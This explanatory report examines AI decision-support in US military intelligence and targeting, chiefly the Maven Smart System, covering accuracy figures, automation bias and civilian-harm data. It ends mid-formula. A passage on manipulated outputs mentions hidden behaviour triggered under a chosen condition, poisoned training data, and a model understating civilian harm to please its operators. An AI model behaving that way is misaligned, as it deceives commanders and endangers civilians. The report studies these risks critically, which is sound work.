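# Military AI in Intelligence Analysis and Command: Misplaced Trust and Manipulated Outputs

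## Military decisions and the place of AI in them

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand as long decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). With machine learning, developers instead give the software many examples, and it derives its own patterns from them. This allows systems to do a wider range of work, but it also makes the reasons behind any single output much harder to trace.

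Military uses of AI include sorting intelligence, forecasting which aircraft parts will wear out, drafting plans and proposing targets. Targeting is the clearest example of how a machine's output becomes a human decision, because errors can kill people and the United States has published its targeting procedure in detail.

### Intelligence and command

Commanders need to know what is going on before they can decide what to do. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* describes the work of finding out as a four-step intelligence cycle. In direction, staff decide what the commander needs to know, rank the questions and assign satellites, aircraft or human sources to them. Collection gathers raw material, such as images, intercepted signals, agents' reports and public posts. Processing turns this material into intelligence, and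 dissemination gets the intelligence to the person who needs it, in time and in a usable form.

Most of the judgement happens during processing. NATO's *AJP-2*, the alliance's intelligence doctrine, divides this stage into collation, evaluation, analysis and integration, and interpretation. Analysts group related items, ask how far to believe each one, fit them together and work out what they mean. Evaluation is the easiest step to skip when software does the processing, because a tidy output looks as though somebody has already done it.

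Command and control is the set of people, procedures and systems by which a commander understands a situation and directs forces. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) compare two official definitions. NATO's covers the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders. The American one also includes the equipment, communications and facilities that commanders use, so it counts the software that displays a battle as part of command and control. US forces treat the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, in this way. It is their main AI-enabled platform for intelligence, targeting and command.

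### One building, from image to approval

The targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases, which can overlap: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons and other means, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment.

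In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a long building at the edge of a town, with several trucks in its walled yard. The commander has told the staff to find the enemy's rocket supplies, and an analyst who thinks the trucks could be carrying rockets nominates the building as a target. US doctrine defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary, so the nomination depends on what the building is used for, which an overhead photograph cannot show directly.

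The staff open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on the building. Analysts record who uses the building and how it fits into the enemy's supply system. Once the folder meets a minimum standard, the building goes on a list of candidate targets.

The next step, vetting, is optional. The commander can ask the intelligence agencies whether the staff have described the building correctly, but their answer is not binding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would overwhelm the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. Validation is required for every candidate. A board or similar body checks the building against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when troops may use force). A building that passes goes onto the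 joint target list, or onto a restricted list if conditions apply.

The staff also keep a no-strike list of places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as schools, hospitals, embassies and religious sites. A building on that list is not a target. The list protects only places that somebody has identified and entered, and the staff have to keep updating it.

Specialists then match weapons to the building and estimate collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and their property. Planners rank the building against other targets. The draft list may hold more targets than the force can strike in the period, so planners draw a cut line where resources will probably run out. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list.

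By then much of the detail has been lost, because staff condense each folder into a short brief and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. In the imagined case, the approving officer might see a name, a function, a proposed weapon and an estimate of civilian harm, but not the photograph or the analyst's guess about the trucks, which are several summaries removed.

This process is possible only when there is enough time. If the trucks start their engines, the staff switch to dynamic targeting, which is used for targets of opportunity in current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. Its steps are find (detect the object), fix (establish where and what it is), track (keep watching it), target (choose a weapon and clear any restrictions), engage (strike) and assess (check the result). The same general standards of intelligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff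 accept that the staff may know such a target in less detail before they strike it.

### Three kinds of AI

An image classifier is a model trained on labelled pictures. It labels objects in a new picture and gives each label a confidence score, such as "rocket truck, 0.91". This score can be read as a 91 per cent chance that the label is right only if testers have checked, on similar pictures, that labels scored at 0.91 are correct about nine times in ten. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A classifier trained on desert images may keep giving high scores on images of snowy terrain while its accuracy drops. Even if the truck is labelled correctly, the label does not establish that the building stores rockets.

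Fusion software joins many data feeds into one picture. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. By the company's account, it can alert an operator when the data meet a rule the operator has set. For the imagined building, such software might link the trucks to an intercepted call nearby and to a database entry that reads "depot". Weak clues can become strong when combined, but they can also mislead if the call came from a passerby or if two apparently separate records both go back to one old report.

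Language models are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and write responses to requests. Staff can use them to summarise reports, answer questions about a target or draft the commander's briefing. CSET cautions that they can present incorrect information confidently and make up justifications for it. A smaller error, such as leaving out an analyst's doubt, may do as much harm. For example, a summary might change "possible military storage" to "military storage site", and nothing in it would look wrong to the reader.

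Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should stop talking about "AI" as one thing. A face-matching program may produce false matches, while a program that transcribes intercepted speech may get a local dialect wrong. Considering each kind separately is useful for testing a single component, but a headquarters may use several in a chain. A classifier's label becomes an entry in the fused intelligence picture, and that entry becomes a sentence in the briefing. Unless the designers pass along the classifier's confidence score, such as 0.91, the briefing presents the label to the commander as fact.

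### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon formally differs from all of these. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that US definitions rest mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the technology's sophistication. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A fairly simple missile that homes in on enemy radars can therefore qualify, while a much more advanced program that ranks thousands of buildings does not, so long as a person orders each strike.

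In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this line leaves a gap. The directive does not cover software that recommends targets, and they attribute the lack of scrutiny to a belief that such software leaves human judgement intact. In their view, these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

Suppose satellite images cover 4,000 buildings and the analysts have time to study 40. Software ranks all 4,000. The analysts choose freely among the top 40, but the ranking has in effect excluded the other 3,960, because nobody will open those files. The order of the 40, the confidence scores and the choice of weapons on offer narrow the decision further. An officer can still refuse to strike the building with the trucks, but the facts that might lead her to refuse would mostly have to reach her through the same software.

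The memo works through an example of this kind. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm, and the analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. Yet the target's ranking, the options and the estimate of harm all come from the same system, so if any of them is wrong, all three people are weighing wrong information.

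Commanders have always depended on staff to filter what they see, and US doctrine prescribes the briefs and summaries, so AI did not create this dependence. But a commander can ask an analyst how she knows something, and may remember how her last ten judgements turned out. The commander may not be able to get a comparable account from a model. An analyst might also misread a single yard, whereas a classifier that confuses water tankers with rocket trucks will repeat the mistake in every yard it scans.

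*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that software which fuses feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The paper followed a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The proposal is narrower than it first appears, because it still requires the software to select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read literally, it would miss the harder case of a system whose every recommendation a person approves, although Bondar and Mande also want to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

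### The trust problem

The person using an AI system's output to make a military decision cannot fully check it in the time she has, so she relies on the system's reputation. Anyone who can change the output can therefore change her decision.

To check the claim about the building, she would have to look at the images again, read the intercepted call in its original language, find out who wrote "depot" in the database and when, and perhaps send a drone. That could take days, and dynamic targeting may leave her only minutes. She may also be unable to get some of the information she needs. Trabucco and Larsen point to the military's dependence on proprietary "black box" models and note that it is uncertain how far civilian contractors can use classified data to train and test their systems. Developers generally use synthetic data instead, so it is uncertain how well the results hold in a real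 operation.

So she relies on what she knows about the system, which is that it has usually been right, her colleagues use it, and headquarters approved it. This is reasonable. People rely on maps and altimeters in the same way, and an officer who rechecked everything would get no benefit from the software and might lose lives through delay. But the system's reputation reflects its overall performance, and she has to decide about one building. A good record on tanks in open country is weak evidence of how the system will perform on trucks in a town. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, makes this problem worse, but even a level-headed officer would face it.

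Someone who wants a building destroyed or spared can alter an image, database record, model or summary that the commander's decision depends on, without having to persuade the commander or forge an order. The tampering is more likely to go unnoticed if the source has rarely been wrong, because people check such sources less closely.

### Inherited errors and manipulated outputs

A commander can receive a false output that nobody intended. Suppose the building really was an army depot until three years ago, when the soldiers left and the town opened a clinic there. Nobody corrected the database or added the clinic to the no-strike list. The trucks are delivering medicine. The classifier labels them as trucks, the fusion software links them to the old database entry, and the language model writes "active military depot". Each program has worked as its designers intended. The result is an inherited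 error, which is a false output caused by wrong or outdated input that nobody meant to falsify.

In a second version of the story, the database correctly lists a clinic, but the enemy parks two dummy rocket launchers in the yard and posts messages from invented residents about soldiers arriving at night, hoping that a strike on patients will turn opinion against the attacker. The briefing again describes a military site, but this time it is a manipulated output, meaning one that someone, or the model itself, has caused in order to steer a decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list other causes of manipulated outputs, including corrupted training data and hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a chosen condition. They also raise the possibility that, with no enemy involved, a model plays down expected civilian harm because its operators would prefer a low figure.

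The two briefings could be word for word the same on screen, but the remedies differ. Inherited errors collect wherever records are old or thin, regardless of who benefits. Fresher data will remove some of them, and an audit of past outputs can give a rough idea of how many remain. A manipulator, however, can choose a case that passes the checks he knows about, so a system's accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how well it will perform against him. An inherited error can also become a manipulation, for example if the enemy learns that the attacker's database still lists the clinic as a depot and sends army trucks past it to keep the entry looking current.

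## What the fielded systems do and how accurate they are

An officer who trusts a system because it has usually been right needs to know how often it has been right. Armed forces publish more about their AI's speed and number of users than about its errors. The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System.

### From drone video to a common platform

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more footage than analysts could view, and some of it was never reviewed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed that software do the first viewing. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model could put a white dot on the screen whenever one particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who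 approved Project Maven in April 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes this account from *Project Maven*, a book for which the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson conducted hundreds of interviews.

The team sent object-detection models to Somalia that December. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. By the end of 2018 Maven had reached more than 60 sites.

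At first, units saw Maven's detections in whatever program they already used for drone video. Palantir then built a dedicated platform, which became the Maven Smart System. "Maven" is the name of the programme, which includes image-labelling models from many suppliers, while the Maven Smart System is the software people use to view and act on those labels. A false label on the screen may come from a model, an old record in a data feed or the way the platform combined the two.

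The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020 and used it from 2022 to help Ukraine. It then spread to every US military service, and NATO bought its own version in March 2025. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and infers about 80,000 a year later. The second number is much less certain because it is extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

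In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management platform.

### Intelligence analysis

In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and mark possible targets with a yellow box. An analyst sees the boxes on a map alongside the other feeds and decides whether each label is right and whether the object deserves more attention.

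The case for having a model view images first is that there is too much data for analysts to review unaided. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Cukor has said that before his staff had such tools, they spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Even a model that does the first viewing badly may still find things that nobody would otherwise have looked for. But analysts mostly check the boxes the model has drawn, so they can catch a false label more easily than a missed object.

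Palantir added language models through a separate layer, its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can upload documents and ask questions about them, or build assistants that draw on their organisation's own data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. In the imagined case of the building with trucks in its yard, an analyst could ask how often trucks had come at night during the past month. The answer would depend on every detection in the series, and the analyst would have to go back through the images to check it.

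The first language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir brought onto classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a contract dispute, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which of these models would run inside Maven. Staff who have learned where one model tends to make mistakes cannot assume that its replacement will make mistakes in the same places.

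The Pentagon also buys language models for work outside Maven. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps. For example, an agent might search a database, compare the results with last week's report and draft an update, which a person may then read without ever seeing the search.

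The furthest-reaching plan is to automate the intelligence report itself. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, took over much of Maven in 2022. By September 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, was saying that Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. This forecast is not evidence that commanders now receive such reports. If they do, no analyst will have judged how much to trust each item before the report goes out, unless the agency adds a separate check.

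### Targeting support

An exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020 shows the basic sequence. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers looked at the picture and agreed, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026), the test as a whole did not go especially well, but within two years the platform had become central to the corps's targeting.

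The current platform covers more of the targeting cycle. When a user selects a detected object, the software finds nearby aircraft, artillery and other weapons and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

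Copying target data by hand from one system to another is slow and introduces errors. Joining the systems avoids those errors, but it also removes some of the occasions when a second person would have looked at the target afresh. The option ranked first on time and fuel can still be the worst for people near the target. The display marks friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, but a clinic missing from the no-strike list would have no blue box.

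The platform's first sustained use in a large war was in support of Ukraine. From May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps regularly passed Ukrainian forces "points of interest", a term chosen to avoid the impression that the United States was fighting Russia. Each package often gave a possible target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus reports that the corps passed on 70 points of interest on some days and 267 on its busiest.

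### Twenty people, two thousand people and five thousand targets

The most quoted claim about Maven, that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000, goes back to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps developed the platform in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco wrote that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

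Her evidence came mainly from interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 with people who had built or used the system. Her team also watched one development exercise. The comparison includes no count of targets, hours or mistakes, so a reader cannot tell what "performance" means. It is also between exercises, which end with live fire at practice targets, and a war in which the enemy was hiding and civilians were present. The figure of 20 leaves out the staff of at least 21 companies that helped to develop the software.

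The claim has since become stronger. In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people in 2022 "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel". This suggests that someone measured the labour saved, but the evidence is only that people who know the system well judge that a small cell can keep up with a famous large one in an exercise. That may be true, and it would still be a big change, but it doesn't show whether the small cell chooses targets as well.

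Manson's figures for targets per day, which come from NGA officials, have changed in a similar way. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could "process" about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, changed this to "hitting" 1,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, puts the number of targets America can "identify and hit" at 5,000. Processing a target could mean just opening a file and rejecting it, whereas hitting one takes a weapon and a crew. The claim about processing is safer to repeat, though it is still an official's estimate of capacity.

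The first day of the 2026 war with Iran is a poor measure of how quickly software finds new targets, because an attacker who chooses when a war starts can prepare the target list and position aircraft beforehand. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which is sometimes cited as confirmation of the software's speed. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Manson confirmed that US forces were using Maven with language models, but said the number "doesn't have to be because of AI".

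If the speeds are real, they leave little time for checking. Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people split that work equally, each has 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to compare a label with its image, but not to find out who wrote an old database entry. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up.

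### Logistics

Supply planning attracts less attention than targeting, although a force that finds targets faster will also run out of ammunition faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use US Army artillery resupply as a case study. Staff forecast how much ammunition each unit will need, collect reports of what each has left, draw up an order, and plan how to move the ammunition over roads that may be damaged or under threat. They still do much of this by email, voice and spreadsheet.

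The proposed software would take in planned targets, stocks, available trucks and road conditions. It would keep a draft order up to date and suggest delivery routes, much as parcel companies do. A logistics officer would see which units were likely to run short, and a commander would decide when to send the order. This combined system does not yet exist, though the Army is developing some of the parts.

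The main obstacle is the data in the Army's stock reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A planning program would pass those faults on. Suppose a battery reports 300 rounds and fires 100 a day. The software calculates three days of supply and schedules a convoy that will arrive in two. If the report left out 150 rounds fired that morning, the battery will run out half a day before the trucks arrive. The software calculated correctly from a wrong stock figure, so this is an inherited error like the outdated depot entry.

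Maintenance forecasting uses sensor readings, hours of use and repair records. A model compares an aircraft's engine with engines that failed in the past and estimates the chance that a part will fail within a set period, such as the next 50 flying hours. Maintenance staff see a ranked list and decide which aircraft to ground. Errors should be easier to count here than in targeting, because a part either fails or does not. But once a mechanic removes a part because of a forecast, it can no longer fail in use, so a needless removal can look like a success unless somebody inspects the part afterwards.

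Casualty evacuation is a matching problem with much less room for error. A planning tool needs the location and condition of each wounded person, the position of vehicles and aircraft, the threats along each route and the number of free places in each hospital. It can then suggest which vehicle or aircraft should take each person to which hospital. The medical officer has to decide whether the suggested order is acceptable, because the plan with the shortest total travel time might leave a badly wounded person until last. Hospital capacity can change within minutes, so a suggestion may be out of date by the time the officer reads it.

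In all three cases the software deals with the force's own people and equipment, so staff can check its output directly, for example by calling a battery to ask how many rounds it has. They can't check a targeting system's output about the enemy this way.

### Command

A commander uses the same platform to see where forces are and to compare what they might do next. Palantir describes the Maven Smart System as a live, synchronised view of the battlefield that all its users share. In a 2023 demonstration of Palantir's language-model platform, an analyst asked an assistant about an enemy force and received several courses of action (outline plans for the commander to choose from). The scenario was illustrative, and CSIS treats it as a sign of what Palantir wanted to build.

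Much of the command work in air operations remains outside such systems. Planning a day of US air missions normally takes 72 hours. Besides choosing targets and weapons, staff assign aircraft and crews, arrange refuelling, escorts and radio frequencies, and write it all into an air tasking order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staff have done much of the target coordination in Excel and PowerPoint, with different commands holding different versions of the same target list. An outdated version can lead to civilian deaths or an attack on friendly troops.

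They propose software that would keep one current list, suggest how to allocate aircraft and draft the orders. The Air Force already has some AI tools for parts of this work, but they found none that manages the whole cycle. A faster cycle would help a commander whose priorities change overnight, but it would also leave less time for somebody to notice that a target's description was out of date.

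It is harder to judge the accuracy of such software for command than for image analysis. Testers can compare the label "tank" with the object on the ground, but they have no single correct plan to compare a recommendation with, and they can't know how the enemy would have responded to a plan the commander rejected. They can check whether a plan breaks a rule, sends an aircraft farther than its fuel allows or relies on a unit that is not there. They can also ask experienced officers to rate plans without telling the officers who or what wrote them, but a plan that passes both tests may still be bad.

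Other armed forces have comparable systems, but less is public about them. Ukraine has Delta, which gives its forces a shared digital picture of the battlefield, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to support targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say these systems differ substantially but all combine intelligence from many sources. They refer to Chinese "experimentation" with decision-support systems at the strategic and tactical levels, which does not necessarily mean that Chinese commanders rely on them. Figures for Maven cannot safely be applied to any of these systems or to those Russia uses.

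### What the accuracy figures measure

A single accuracy figure can mean several things. Suppose a classifier scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket trucks. It finds 90 of the rocket trucks and wrongly labels one per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles as rocket trucks, which makes 99 false alarms. Its accuracy could be reported as almost 99 per cent, the share of all vehicles it classified correctly, or as 90 per cent, the share of rocket trucks it found. But only 90 of the 189 vehicles it labelled "rocket truck" are rocket trucks, so when an officer sees that label, it has a 48 per cent chance of being right.

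A supplier could honestly advertise any of these three percentages. The officer mainly needs the last one, which depends on how rare the object is. If the same classifier scanned an area with only ten rocket trucks among 10,000 vehicles, it would find nine and raise about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its rocket-truck labels would be wrong.

Published figures for Maven rarely include this information. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report that, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Manson's book describes much lower accuracy in the same period. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain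 and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Kraus, drawing on the book's account of the early Somalia deployment, writes that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time.

These reports could be consistent with each other, because the 80 per cent figure covers an algorithm on one type of drone in one theatre, the lowest figures are for new terrain, and the reports may be counting different things. A much-quoted later figure comes from Manson's February 2024 reporting for Bloomberg, in which Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. The sequence of 80, 30 and 60 per cent should not be read as a trend.

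Weather and battle damage are recurring causes of error. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. This is good evidence that users can notice a general decline in quality, but weaker evidence that they can spot a single wrong label in routine use.

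The models have almost certainly improved since the first deployment. CSIS says the platform's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no error rate. The military has not published a current figure for how often a yellow box is right for a given object, region and season, and no error rate is public for the language-model summaries or the weapon suggestions.

In November 2026, Vals AI, an outside evaluation company, gave leading general-purpose models satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a US strike had hit a primary school in February, and asked them to mark military targets. The photographs, from 2024 and 2025, showed a wall between the school and a neighbouring military compound. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any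 other model. Anthropic called the results unacceptable.

The task pushed the models towards finding something, because it asked for targets and the compound next door was a real one. Vals counted a trial as an error if a point fell inside the school's outline or if a box covered the building, so a loosely drawn box around the compound might also have counted. A briefing based on such a box could still send a weapon to the school's side of the wall. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that Vals tested 14 models and said the study does not measure ordinary targeting accuracy in real combat. The study also did not test Maven, which combines specialised vision models with other intelligence.

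A correct detection can also lead to a disputed strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were farm labourers driving home. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. An accuracy test for object detection would have scored the detection as a success whoever the men were, because the software had correctly found a vehicle.

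### Civilian deaths in Somalia

If AI makes targeting more precise, as its advocates say, civilian harm per strike should fall after its introduction. Shabibi tested this with records from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm and has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. He compared the two years before Maven reached the country in December 2017 with the two years after.

According to Bot Mutiny, alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards.

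Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. The earlier period had about 0.39 deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate of about 0.52 deaths per strike. The change in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with numbers this small, a standard statistical test would not rule chance out.

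The campaign also changed in other ways. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. Lower-level commanders could now approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. The new rules took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven includes both strict and loose rules.

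US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), officials attributed the increase to Somali partner forces, which they said had become more capable and were gathering information that helped develop more targets. The command has an interest in that explanation, but more active partners would raise the number of strikes with or without AI.

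The Airwars counts also cannot show which strikes used AI. The operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's software at first, so some strikes in the "after" period may have involved no AI. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the analysis that Airwars published. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI anywhere, and Shabibi accepts that it is close to impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

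The comparison therefore cannot separate Maven's effect from the effects of the looser rules and the busier campaign. It does weaken any confident claim that the technology made the Somalia strikes safer, since neither deaths nor deaths per strike fell. Maven might still have prevented some deaths, or it might have contributed to more by helping to produce more targets. To distinguish these possibilities, investigators would need records showing, for each strike, whether the software was running, what it detected, and whether anyone relied on the detection.

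## Trust, reliability and the errors that pass review

A record that someone relied on a detection would not show whether she trusted it, or whether it deserved her trust. An army that wants to know why its staff didn't catch a false output has to distinguish these three things, though people often call them all "trust".

### Trust, reliance and reliability

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help someone reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is an act, such as nominating a building as a target or sending a convoy because of an AI system's output. Lee and See connect the two through a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow.

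A survey in which soldiers say they are sceptical of AI is weak evidence that they check its outputs. An analyst who distrusts a classifier may follow it anyway because she has 72 seconds and no other information. Another may trust the classifier but not use it, because opening the program takes longer than looking at the picture. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids.

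A system's reliability is how often its output is correct under stated conditions, and a reliability figure given without those conditions means little. One example is how often the label "rocket truck" is right on clear daylight images of open country.

Calibrated reliance means following a system as far as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Lee and See describe three aspects of how well a person's trust matches a machine's abilities. The first is whether trust exceeds those abilities (overtrust) or falls short of them (distrust). The second is resolution, which is how much trust changes when the abilities change. If an officer's trust slips only from "very high" to "high" when snow halves a classifier's accuracy, it has poor resolution. The third is specificity, which is how closely trust follows differences between parts of the system and changes over time. An officer with highly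 specific trust judges the vehicle labels separately from the written summaries and revises both judgments as conditions change during the day. This is hard to do on a platform that shows labels, database entries and summaries together on one screen.

People base their trust in a machine on its past performance, how it works, and its intended purpose. An officer usually cannot examine how a proprietary model works, so she has only its record and its stated purpose. She may also trust the model before she has any record to judge it by. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators who had read a description of a system's purpose trusted it highly from the start. In another, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but not when they had heard gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred. An officer who hears that Maven "works" may likewise trust it before she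 has seen how it performs.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Later research mostly calls over-reliance "automation bias" and the rejection of sound algorithmic advice "algorithm aversion".

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to in a military setting. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no alert. An analyst would make this error if a classifier drew no box around a rocket truck under a camouflage net and she moved on without looking at the rest of the image. In an error of commission, the user acts on a wrong output. The analyst would make this error if the classifier labeled a water tanker as a rocket truck and she nominated the yard as a target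 without looking closely. Lee and See give a real case of omission from civilian shipping. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Kahn and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. Kahn (2025) adds in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the navy has told F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb and a manual correction makes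 a crash more likely.

A bad result does not prove either bias. If a system is right 98 times in 100 and nothing about the case looks odd, an officer who follows it and turns out to be wrong has relied on it about as much as she should. To call her biased, an investigator needs to show that she ignored a warning sign or skipped a check she had time to make. The same standard applies to an officer who rejects the system's output. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are the usual cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the thing to be detected is. In the earlier example of 100 rocket trucks among 10,000 vehicles, 99 of the 189 "rocket truck" labels were wrong. An analyst who stops opening them is reacting to real errors, though she will also miss the 90 correct labels.

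One person can trust some of a platform's outputs too much and others too little. An officer may accept every vehicle label and reject every suggested weapon, so her average behaviour across the platform could look well calibrated even though her trust is poorly calibrated on both tasks.

### How a more accurate system can let more errors through

Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are false. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those false outputs that human review detects. The share of all outputs that are false and still pass review is then

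*e* × (1 − *c*).

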